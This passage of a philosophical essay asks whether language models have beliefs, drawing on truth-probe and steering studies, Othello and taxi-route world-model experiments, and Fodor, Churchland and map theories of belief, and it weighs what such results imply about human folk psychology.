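Yablo also describes cases in which a content that depends on the outside world is the better cause. In one, Yablo feels anxious about being in Paris, however Yablo comes to think of the place as Paris, and no simple description of Yablo's internal states would cover all the possibilities. In another, someone wins a game show because most of their beliefs about snack food are true, whatever the questions turn out to be.

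The Paris case is a poor analogy for truth directions because a simple internal description is available if one line in activation space really does separate everything a language model represents as true from everything it represents as false. The better a probe works, the easier it is to say that position along the line causes the behaviour and that content is unnecessary. The game show is a better analogy because, if a language model does well on an exam it has never seen, part of the explanation may be that what it represents is mostly true, which is a fact about the model and the world together.

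On James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y, roughly, if an intervention on X would change Y while other relevant factors stay fixed. Woodward does not require us to hold fixed whatever realises X, because changing the temperature of a gas always changes the motion of some of its molecules. An intervention on whether an activation represents a statement as true may therefore change the activation's numbers, as it inevitably would.

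On this view, whether content makes a difference depends on which contents we compare. PhilPapers' *externalism and mental causation* describes someone who puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it is frozen. If they had believed it was steaming hot, they would have left it alone. If they had grown up on Putnam's planet, their belief would have been about twin water, but they would still have heated the bucket. So content matters when we compare "frozen" with "hot", but not when we compare water with twin water, which everyday explanations rarely need to do.

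Interventionism also suggests how steering can mislead. Raising someone's total cholesterol has no single effect on their risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. Similarly, some vectors that move a probe's reading to "true" change a model's answers much more than others do. It may therefore be wrong to describe the experimenters as "making the model represent the statement as true".

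### Evidence that effects follow meaning

To find out whether the pitch or the meaning of a soprano's word breaks a glass, we can have her sing another word at the same pitch, or the same word an octave lower. Researchers can run a similar test on a model. If a state causes behaviour because of its content, its effects should stay the same when the wording, language or task changes but the meaning does not. Its effects should also depend on what else the model has read, as they would for a sensible believer.

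Suppose a model reads "The bakery is closed on Mondays", and an experimenter pushes its judgment of the sentence towards false. The table compares a push that works through the sentence's meaning with one that only makes the English word "yes" more likely.

| Question after the push | Usual answer | If the effect follows content | If the push favours "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ann buy bread there on Monday? | No | Yes | Yes |
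| Will Ann find the door locked on Monday? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can Ann buy bread there on Monday? (asked and answered in French) | Non | Oui | Non |
| The bakery burned down last week. Can Ann buy bread there on Monday? | No | No | Yes |

A vector could pass one or two of these tests by accident, but it would be hard to pass many without a state that interacts with information about bread, doors and fires as the sentence's meaning requires. Some steering results look more like the last column. For example, the features that Tiwari and colleagues removed seemed to control which word the model produced, even when the model was supposed to be lying.

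Stich could accept a perfect score and still say that the behaviour is caused by the internal property that correlates with the meaning, rather than by the meaning itself. But folk psychology's predictions would then be largely true of the model's states, which Fodor made a condition of vindication. The remaining disagreement would be about causation in general.

### When plausible conclusions look valid

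A logical argument can be valid and have a false conclusion. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used this to examine how a model's representations of validity and plausibility interact. They called a conclusion plausible if it was true in the real world. They wrote 1,280 short arguments about familiar categories and asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether each was valid. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models when they answered without reasoning first.

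| Kind of argument | Example | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 97% |
| Valid, implausible | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid, plausible | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | 67.5% | 91% |
| Invalid, implausible | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | 98% | 97% |

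Psychologists call this a content effect, and people show it too. An argument's subject matter influences a judgment that should depend only on its form. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect by averaging how much accuracy drops when plausibility conflicts with validity. For Qwen2.5-32B, this is

½ [(1.00 − 0.61) + (0.98 − 0.675)] ≈ 0.35.

A value of 0 would mean that plausibility has no influence, and 1 that it decides everything. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 0.21.

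The researchers then computed two difference-of-means vectors from activations just before the reply, one for validity and one for plausibility. The labels were the model's own verdicts, on arguments for the validity vector and on single statements for the plausibility vector. In late layers, adding or subtracting the validity vector could reverse nearly all of the model's judgments of validity, and the plausibility vector did the same for judgments of truth. The two vectors were also similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.64 in these two models.

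Each vector also worked on the other task. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where the plausibility vector could reverse more than three quarters of validity judgments, and vice versa. In the tenth, the figure was about half. Models with more similar vectors tended to have stronger content effects. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10).

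The vectors are similar, so it is not surprising that steering with each one changes the model's judgments on the other task. Suppose that the plausibility vector is (1, 0) and the validity vector is (0.6, 0.8), which makes their cosine similarity 0.6. The model classifies an argument as valid if 0.6 × (first number) + 0.8 × (second number) is positive. An argument with the activation (−0.5, −0.25) scores −0.5, so the model classifies it as invalid. Adding the plausibility vector changes the activation to (0.5, −0.25) and the score to 0.1, so the model now classifies the argument as valid. The calculation is the same whatever the vectors represent, so the steering results don't show what they represent.

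### Wrong content, no content or a blend

One explanation is that the model represents whether the conclusion is true and mistakenly uses this to judge whether the argument is valid. Content would still be causing the behaviour, but it would be the wrong content for the task. Folk psychology can accommodate such mistakes, since people make them too. But this explanation predicts only that plausibility will influence judgments of validity. When the task is to classify "Some dogs are cats" as true or false, there is no argument to assess, so it is unclear why a validity vector should have such a large effect.

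Alternatively, both vectors may mainly control the reply. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so pushing a model towards either may just make it more likely to approve. The researchers partly addressed this with two other tasks, judging whether a request was harmful or harmless and whether one category was broader or narrower than another. The vectors for these tasks had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 to the validity vector, so the validity and truth vectors don't overlap just because both tasks have two possible answers. However, "true" is closer to "valid" in ordinary use than "harmless" is, so they may still overlap because of the words. Researchers could test this by telling the model only after the argument whether "A" or "B" means "valid".

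A third explanation is that the model has one blended content, roughly "correct", which it applies to both statements and arguments. This would account for steering in both directions and for the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that such a blend could arise because most valid arguments in ordinary texts also have true premises, so a model has few examples from which to learn the difference between validity and truth. In Dretske's terms, the structuring cause of the answer "valid" would then involve both validity and truth.

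Validity and truth can't be completely blended, at least in Qwen2.5-32B, which classified more than 60% of the conflicting arguments correctly. The researchers also subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task. Adding a scaled version of this difference at a well-chosen layer reduced the model's content effect from 0.35 to 0.07, so its activations must contain something that distinguishes the two tasks. But overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly.

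Written reasoning reduced the content effect to about 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B, but across the models the vectors remained about as similar as before. The overlap therefore doesn't produce the bias by itself. Reasoning may move activations further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". In the worked example, an argument with a score of −2 would still be at −1.4 after the same push. This fits the researchers' plots, in which activations formed tighter and more widely separated groups after reasoning.

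A blend or a shared tendency to approve fits the steering results better than a simple use of the wrong content, but the data do not show which of the two is right. The difference matters for vindication because a state that means "correct" would have a content that explains the model's answers, whereas a tendency to say approving words would not. The content "correct" would still not quite be that of the belief that an argument is valid.

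### The same worry about brains

The general argument for content epiphenomenalism, the view that a state's content has no effect on behaviour, applies to brains as well as artificial networks. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings, and if content depends on the environment, two people in the same brain state could have different beliefs. Anyone who accepts the argument for models must also accept it for people, so it can't show that people have beliefs and models don't.

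Brains and models can still differ in how closely the effects of their states follow meaning. A bilingual person who reads in French that the bakery is closed on Mondays will usually make the same plans as if they had read it in English, and will change those plans on learning that it now closes on Tuesdays instead. Researchers have to check whether each kind of state in a model follows meaning in this way, and the results can vary a lot. When models answered without reasoning first, the content effect ranged from 0.06 in Qwen3-32B to 0.42 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a verdict that depends mostly on an argument's form in one model may depend heavily on its subject matter in another.

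## World-state maps and the language of thought

A truth probe classifies one sentence at a time. Other probes recover a whole situation from a network's activations, such as the positions of pieces on a game board, and researchers can check the result against the actual board. These world-state representations have a more definite subject matter than a truth direction. They also look more like maps than lists of sentences, although some defenders of belief have argued that thought needs sentence-like states.

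### A board decoded from a list of moves

In Othello, one player has black discs and the other has white, and they take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves records only where the players placed their discs.

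Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million such lists, which they generated from random legal play. The network had the same design as a language model, with squares such as C5 in place of words, and it never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without any game that opened with C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the low error rate was not just a result of memorising games.

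They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A flexible probe can do some of the computation itself, so *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that the probe, not the model, computed the board. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, which is evidence against this possibility. Still, training might only have arranged the moves more conveniently for the probe.

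Editing the network's representation of the board gave stronger evidence. Li and his co-authors adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one chosen square differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards were not in the network's training data, so it probably computes legal moves from information about individual squares.

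Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work on the same network if the labels are changed to mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
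|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer: black, white or empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If an activation contains the pair (m, t), black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe can therefore recover m but not colour, even though m and t together determine colour.

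Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's representation of the board just by adding a probe's direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02.

The network's state is therefore about whose disc is on a square, and researchers who looked only for colour would have missed its simple form. This is a warning for eliminativists, because scientists who can't find a state that matches one everyday description of a belief may still find one that matches a slightly different everyday description.

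The network seems to use both the board and some quicker method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board in those positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the randomly generated games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

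This replicates the legal play, but their evidence about the internal board is weaker. They looked for a transformation to align the activations of two models, rather than decoding the board with probes, and found similarities between 69% and 97%. The compared models were trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, the models still made illegal predictions between 24% and 38% of the time, so activations can be similar across models that have not yet learned the rules well.

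Changing the rules is a better test of what the board representation contains. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, for example, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over. Directions found with probes on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the variant nearly as well as directions found on the variant itself. The network seems to encode "this square is mine" in much the same way whichever rules apply, which resembles the ordinary distinction between knowing the position and knowing how to play.

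In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were initially unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. After a suitable rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. The directions are arranged in nearly the same way relative to one another in both versions, like two copies of a map with one turned upside down.

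Similar results exist for chess. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover which piece is on which square, and that editing this information changes a model's moves predictably.

### Places, dates and probabilities

Board games are convenient to study, but language models are trained mostly on text about the world. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and creative works. Linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the other items. Plotting the estimates for many cities produces a recognisable map of the world.

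However, the activation at "Paris" gives the location of Paris but not of Tokyo. Researchers assemble the world map from thousands of separate activations, whereas a single activation in the Othello network encodes all 64 squares. The result for places could therefore fit a long list of separate facts about cities as well as it fits an inner map that the model uses as a whole.

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict sequences produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer who knows the process can't see its current state, but can assign each possible state a probability and update those probabilities with Bayes' theorem after every token.

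Suppose the process has three states, A, B and C, which are equally likely at the start. It produces the token "x" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.1 in each of the others. After seeing "x", the observer assigns probabilities of 0.8 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.1 to C. The process may then change state, so the observer also has to allow for that before the next token.

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Over many sequences, the observer's points can form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues found that a linear transformation of the network's activations reproduced this pattern. The activations also carried information about later tokens beyond what the network needed to predict the next one.

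Researchers call the observer's set of probabilities a "belief state", a technical term from the theory of prediction for a probability distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. Finding a belief state in a network shows that the network tracks what it would need for good predictions. It doesn't show that the network believes anything, since a spreadsheet could calculate the same distribution.

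### Good directions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of an inner map than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. Every column is legal until it fills up, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

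In one study, networks were trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and nearly all the turns they predicted were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between two new points 97% of the time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. They sampled continuations that the network accepted after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They also tried random detours, giving each turn a small chance of changing to another legal turn. The table includes both of Li's Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random ones.

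| Network | Score for treating the same state alike (maximum 1) | Valid journeys or games with a 1% chance of a detour at each move |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 69% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 66% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 99% |

The Othello network that provided the best evidence of an internal board representation also passes this test, but the network trained on human championship games fails it completely. Games and journeys with a purpose cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict them without representing the rest.

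Even the taxi network trained on random routes seemed to lack a coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its directions, they had to add impossible streets and flyovers to fit them. The map they reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more sensible.

But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from activations at least 90% of the time. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one move from the destination, from which the taxi needed a different turn to get there. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn for the new position more than half the time.

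According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network fails mainly because it loses track of its current position. It encodes about 4,500 intersections along overlapping directions, and on long journeys far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and others interfere. In 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they examined, the network failed the test of treating the same state alike, although its activations indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the network's score on that test from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the failures, but the score remains well below 1.

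For the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections by the same strict measure. A follower of Dennett who watched it plan routes might have said it knew the streets, and would have predicted its behaviour well until the first detours.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes fitting a trained model to small new datasets and checking whether it extrapolates as its supposed world model would. Beckmann and colleagues report its finding that models tend to group together states with the same legal next moves. The taxi network also groups intersections this way but still distinguishes them, so such grouping need not mean that a model represents only which moves are available. The grouping even helps the network, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both.

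### Sentences, maps and local rules

According to Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, thinking uses inner representations with a sentence-like structure. The meaning of each representation depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. On this view, a belief is an inner sentence in the belief box.

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs such a structure because it is systematic. Millière and Buckner give an example from language, where anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". If the corresponding thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, that would explain why anyone who can have one can have the other. A network without such parts could be trained to have one thought and not the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that any systematicity it showed would be a lucky result of its training. If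 it did have parts that combined in this way, it would merely be another way of building a language of thought.

Elisabeth Camp replied in 2007 that maps are also systematic. A map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church, because its symbols can swap places. The symbols combine by position, without any grammar. The Othello board is systematic too, since each square can be mine, yours or empty regardless of what is on the others.

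It is less clear whether the network's code also has sentence-like parts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) tests one possible structure, the tensor product, by using it to edit the network's representation of the board. One vector stands for the square and another for what is on it, and multiplying each number in one by each number in the other gives the code for the combination. If C3 is (1, 2) and "mine" is (3, 1), then "C3 is mine" is (3, 1, 6, 2). The vector for C3 would also help to form "C3 is yours", much as a name can appear in several sentences. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to an earlier proposal of this kind. They argued that the product doesn't contain the two original vectors the way a sentence contains its words, so those vectors can't explain what the product does.

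The network's calculations look less systematic than its map of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates this map and then uses it to predict legal moves. Researchers who examined individual neurons in 2024 suspected that the network does the updating with a large collection of separate rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just taken A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it.

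The evidence doesn't rule out a single compact procedure alongside these rules. But if the network relies mostly on local rules, Fodor and Pylyshyn are partly right. The network handles all parts of the board equally well because random games gave it practice everywhere, and nothing in its design guarantees that a rule learned in one corner will work in another. However, this concerns how the network arrives at its representation of the board. A person can also reach a belief through various rules of thumb, and we normally still count it as a belief.

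### One position, many propositions

Several philosophers who accept that people have beliefs have compared them to maps. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that the most basic kind of belief is a map of our surroundings by which we steer. David Lewis suggested in the 1990s that beliefs may be stored more like a map than a set of sentences. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed the idea further, pointing out that a map represents many things at once and that there is no natural way to cut it into pieces that each express one belief.

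We can test this on a position from the start of an Othello game, using Li's labels, with letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black has opened with C5, and White is about to move. The middle of the board looks like this from White's side, and all the other squares are empty.

| | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | empty | yours | empty |
| D | yours | yours | empty |
| E | mine | yours | empty |

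White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter edits D5 from "yours" to "mine" and leaves the other 63 squares unchanged.

| Proposition | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| D5 is yours | True | False |
| E5 is yours | True | True |
| You have four discs on the board | True | False |
| You have more discs than I do | True | True |
| I can play C6 | True | False |
| I can play B5, D3 or F5 | False | True |
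| I can play C4 | True | True |

A single edit changed several propositions and left others unchanged. "D5 is yours" is a good candidate for a separate belief, since there is a direction for it and an experimenter can change it without changing any other square. "You have four discs" is not a separate part of the map. We can make it false only by changing a square, and changing any one of several squares would make it false.

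Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's claim therefore holds for most of what the board represents, but not for individual squares. Othello makes this easier than real life does, because its world is already divided into 64 squares with three possible states each, while a coastline has no such natural units.

The experiments support the claim that editing one square leaves the others unchanged. An average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 test positions means that at least about 900 had no errors, so the network nearly always predicted moves as if only the chosen square had changed. However, the test could not detect a change to another square if it didn't affect the legal moves.

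Li and colleagues also had to repeat the edit at later layers to make it last. In one example, they changed a square at one layer and the network restored its original value at the next. The network was still working from the list of moves, which implied the old board. In this respect, the network's representation of the square is more like a belief that someone keeps checking against the evidence than an entry in a database.

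Nanda and colleagues also found separate directions for discs that have just been flipped. After our edit, the network might still represent that Black's move had just captured D5, which conflicts with D5 being White's. Someone who lost the belief that D5 was Black's could recover it in the same way, from their memory of the capture.

A map makes one law of folk psychology true automatically. If p and "if p then q" are both true on the map, then so is q. But this makes believers too logical. A beginner can see every disc on the board and still overlook that C6 is legal, even though this follows from the discs' positions and the rules. A map theorist can say that the beginner has the information but hasn't used it for this purpose. Similarly, the network needs further computation to get from representing the discs to working out the moves.

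### What maps leave out

Ordinary maps are bad at expressing some things people believe. Camp examined how far mapmakers could extend them, for instance by using a special colour to show that something is absent from a place. Some additions are easy, but others make the map look more and more like a language.

Negation is a mild problem for the Othello board. A square has to be mine, yours or empty, so the board can't represent that D5 isn't yours while leaving open whether it is mine or empty. Probabilities could solve this by dividing the weight between "mine" and "empty".

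Disjunctions about more than one square are harder. Suppose someone knows that C3 and D4 have the same owner but has no idea who it is. Each square is then "mine" with a probability of 0.5, just as it would be for someone who knows nothing about the connection between the two squares.

| C3 and D4 | Knows they have the same owner | Knows nothing about the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Both mine | 0.50 | 0.25 |
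| Both yours | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.50 |

Separate probabilities for each square can't distinguish these two people. A probability for every possible board could. Shai and colleagues found a representation of this kind, but their experiment needed only three hidden states, while 64 squares with three possible states each give 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, combinations. A sentence with "or" in it expresses the same belief in a few words. This is a good reason to think people use something like sentences for at least some of their beliefs.

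General beliefs pose a similar problem. Good players believe that a disc in a corner can never be captured. This is a claim about all games, so no arrangement of discs on a single board represents it. Ramsey's theory accommodates such beliefs by treating a generalisation as a rule for forming judgments. On his view, believing that all ravens are black means being ready to judge any raven we meet to be black.

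The Othello network seems to fit this account well. The position is on its internal board, and the rules of the game are in the weights that update the board and predict moves. But people have rules in a fuller sense, since a player can state the rule about corners, doubt it, and explain it to a friend. The experiments give no reason to think the network can do anything like this with its rules.

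### Churchland's maps

Paul Churchland also thinks that brains and artificial networks use maps, but he draws the opposite conclusion about belief. Philosophy News' *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* summarises his view, which he set out most fully in *Plato's Camera* (2012). For Churchland, training turns a network's activation space into a map of similarities and differences. In a network that classifies faces, for example, similar faces produce nearby activations. He holds that a network's concepts are dense regions of this space, and that it thinks by transforming one vector into another.

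This is a map of possible faces, and each face shown to the network is one point on it. The Othello network's activation space is likewise a map of possible boards, but its activation at a given moment is a detailed map of one board. Map theorists such as Lewis mean this second kind of map when they talk about beliefs. Both descriptions can be true of the same network, so finding maps in activations doesn't by itself favour Churchland.

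Folk psychology doesn't require inner sentences either. Fodor believed in them, but none of his three conditions for vindicating common sense mentions them. The network's state for square D5 meets two of those conditions, since it can be true or false and has causal powers. It meets them more clearly than any truth direction does, because it is about one particular square and its effects on the network's moves depend on the surrounding squares, as they should.

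Fodor's third condition, that common-sense generalisations are largely true of the state, is harder to test. The network predicts legal moves without favouring winning ones, so we can't explain its moves by combining a belief with a desire. It also builds the same board whether a list of moves comes from a real game or an invented one, so the experiments don't distinguish believing that D5 is yours from supposing it. The Othello results show that, for beliefs about particular facts, a map can have some of the structure that folk psychology needs without a language of thought, but having such a map isn't enough to make a system a believer.

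Churchland's best case would be a network that we can't describe accurately in terms of what it treats as true. The taxi network's failures give him some support. In about a quarter of its illegal moves in one test, the signal for a nearby but wrong intersection became the strongest, and the network made a turn that could have been legal there. We can explain these moves in the ordinary way, by saying that the network was mistaken about where it was. In another quarter, the correct intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections added up to favour an illegal turn. It would be misleading to say that the network believed it was somewhere else, and we need the vectors to explain what happened. When the network keeps its place, "it turned east because it was at this corner and the destination was to the east" is a good explanation, and the vectors show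 how the network does this.

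## From language models to human beliefs

Suppose researchers found everything a defender of belief could ask for in a language model, including discrete states that cause behaviour because of their content. People might then say that this vindicated folk psychology, but they could mean any of three things.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the experiments |
|---|---|
| Some language models have belief-like states | A standard for belief that doesn't require human psychology |
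| Distributed networks can have such states | Evidence that the model stores information in the way that was supposed to rule beliefs out |
| Folk psychology is true of people | A reason to expect people to resemble models in this respect |

### Beliefs in models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that whether an artificial system can have beliefs depends largely on what counts as a belief. If a belief is whatever plays the role described by everyday platitudes, or is just a set of dispositions to act and reason, an artificial system can have one. Psychofunctionalists instead take the role from an empirical theory of human cognition, so they may exclude a system whose internal workings are very different from a human's.

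Such a theory can be demanding. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) describes one on which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts them, and tend to hold them more strongly over time. Language models would probably fail to meet this standard. So might aliens who had cities and art but no emotions like ours, yet Shevlin argues that we could hardly make sense of their behaviour without attributing beliefs to them. This is a good reason to prefer a broader standard. Mendozza and Søgaard have already concluded that, by some broad standards, models can have propositional attitudes.

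Critics often object that a model's apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) accept that such failures can be evidence that a model lacks a mental ability, but only if nothing else explains them. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it receives tokens rather than letters. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's.

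### Removing an argument against beliefs

Ramsey and his co-authors argued that if human memory works like their small network, people have no propositional attitudes. Their argument assumes that a network that stores everything in the same connections cannot have discrete beliefs. One clear case of a language model with discrete beliefs would be a counterexample, whether or not brains work like language models. It would also make it harder to argue that people have no beliefs because thinking, as Churchland pictures it, transforms one vector into another.

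The evidence so far provides only part of such a case. A model's judgments about different sentences in a text seem to be separate. But the original argument was about memory, and researchers have had little success changing one belief in a model's weights without affecting others.

### The step to people

The third conclusion is much harder to reach. People learn concepts by moving around in the world and dealing with other people, while a language model learns mainly by adjusting its weights to predict text. It usually loses what it learns in a conversation when the conversation ends. Its architecture also differs from the brain's, so a state found in one need not exist in the other.

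These differences don't rule out a common kind of state. Shevlin compares belief to vision. Vertebrates and insects detect light with cells whose electrical responses go in opposite directions, but both can see. Similarly, human belief might be one variety of something that models also have. However, a biologist who discovers that an insect can see still has to examine dogs to find out whether they can.

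Results from models would be stronger evidence about people if many unrelated systems developed belief-like states when they faced similar problems. Such states would then look like a common solution, and finding them in people too would be less surprising. But language models are not unrelated to people, because they learn from what people write.

### Learning from people who believe in beliefs

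The people who wrote a model's training text constantly describe one another as believing, wanting and hoping. The model could learn belief-like structure from these descriptions even if they were false.

Medieval doctors, for example, attributed illness to an imbalance of four bodily fluids. A model trained only on their writings might well develop a representation of how much black bile a patient had, and use it to predict the doctor's advice. Researchers could find this representation with a probe, and steering it might change the recommended treatment, but none of this would show that black bile makes people ill.

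Shevlin makes a related point about models' reports of their own mental states. People write about their feelings, so we would expect a model trained on their writing to do the same whether or not it had any. For example, when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a vending machine business, Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin thinks this argument gives us reason to doubt such reports but is not strong evidence that models have no mental states.

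Grzankowski and his co-authors call arguments like this, which appeal to a system's causal history, the "etiological strategy". They conclude that such arguments do not prove that models lack minds. That seems right about whether models have beliefs, since a state can play the role of a belief however the model acquired it. The history matters more when we draw conclusions about people from models, because we need to know whether the structure would have appeared without the folk theory in the training text.

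Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this could make. Let B be the claim that people have beliefs, as folk psychology describes them, and M the discovery of belief-like states in a language model. Suppose, for illustration, that B has a probability of 0.5 before the discovery and that P(M | B) is 0.8. If people had no beliefs but wrote as though they did, models might still acquire such states from the text, so P(M | not-B) could be as high as 0.6. The discovery would then raise the probability of B only to

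0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

If the model had learned from data without any folk psychology in it, P(M | not-B) might be only 0.2, and the same discovery would raise the probability to 0.8.

A more hopeful view of the training text is that what people write depends on what goes on in their heads, as well as on their theories about it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that training on text alone produces a model of how agents' states give rise to text. If people's beliefs shape what they write, a good predictor may reconstruct those beliefs, much as Shai's small networks reconstructed the hidden states behind the sequences they were trained on. Belief-like structure in a model would then be indirect evidence about the people who wrote the text. However, a widely shared but false theory could leave similar traces in the text.

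Networks that weren't trained on human prose help answer the objection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses two examples, Shai's networks and the one that learned Othello from lists of moves. Both came to represent a situation they could not observe directly, so a network can keep track of a situation without being trained on folk psychology. But neither has anything like a desire, and people didn't produce the data, so we can learn little about human beliefs from them.

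A better test would use records of what people do, such as their routes through a city, with no text about their minds. The records would have to include people who were misinformed, for instance about which roads were closed. If a network trained on these records developed separate states for what each traveller took to be true and where they wanted to go, it couldn't have copied the distinction from folk psychology.

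### If models turned out to have no beliefs

If language models are too different from brains for finding beliefs in them to tell us much about people, then failing to find any, even after a hard search, would not be much evidence against human beliefs either.

A failure might also mean that the criteria were too strict. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many stricter definitions of belief exclude beliefs that real people hold. Shevlin gives the example of Capgras delusion, in which patients are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, often without working out who made the switch or why. A test that required every belief to fit into a coherent picture of the world would exclude this conviction, and some philosophers do place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

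However, failing to find beliefs in language models could weaken one of the main arguments for human beliefs. Fodor held that common-sense psychology predicts people so well that beliefs must be real. If it predicted a language model's behavior equally well, but researchers who understood the model completely found nothing in it that resembled a belief, then predictive success would be possible without beliefs. Fodor's argument would then be much weaker.

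Fodor's defenders could answer that the model's predictability comes from people. We can predict what a character in a play will do from the character's beliefs, because a playwright with real beliefs made the character act that way. A model trained on human text may be predictable for a similar reason, whereas people have no such author. Shevlin doubts that the comparison with fiction fully explains today's assistants, which keep a consistent personality, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. If Shevlin is right, a failure to find beliefs in these assistants would be a bigger problem for Fodor's argument.

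### Whether to look inside first

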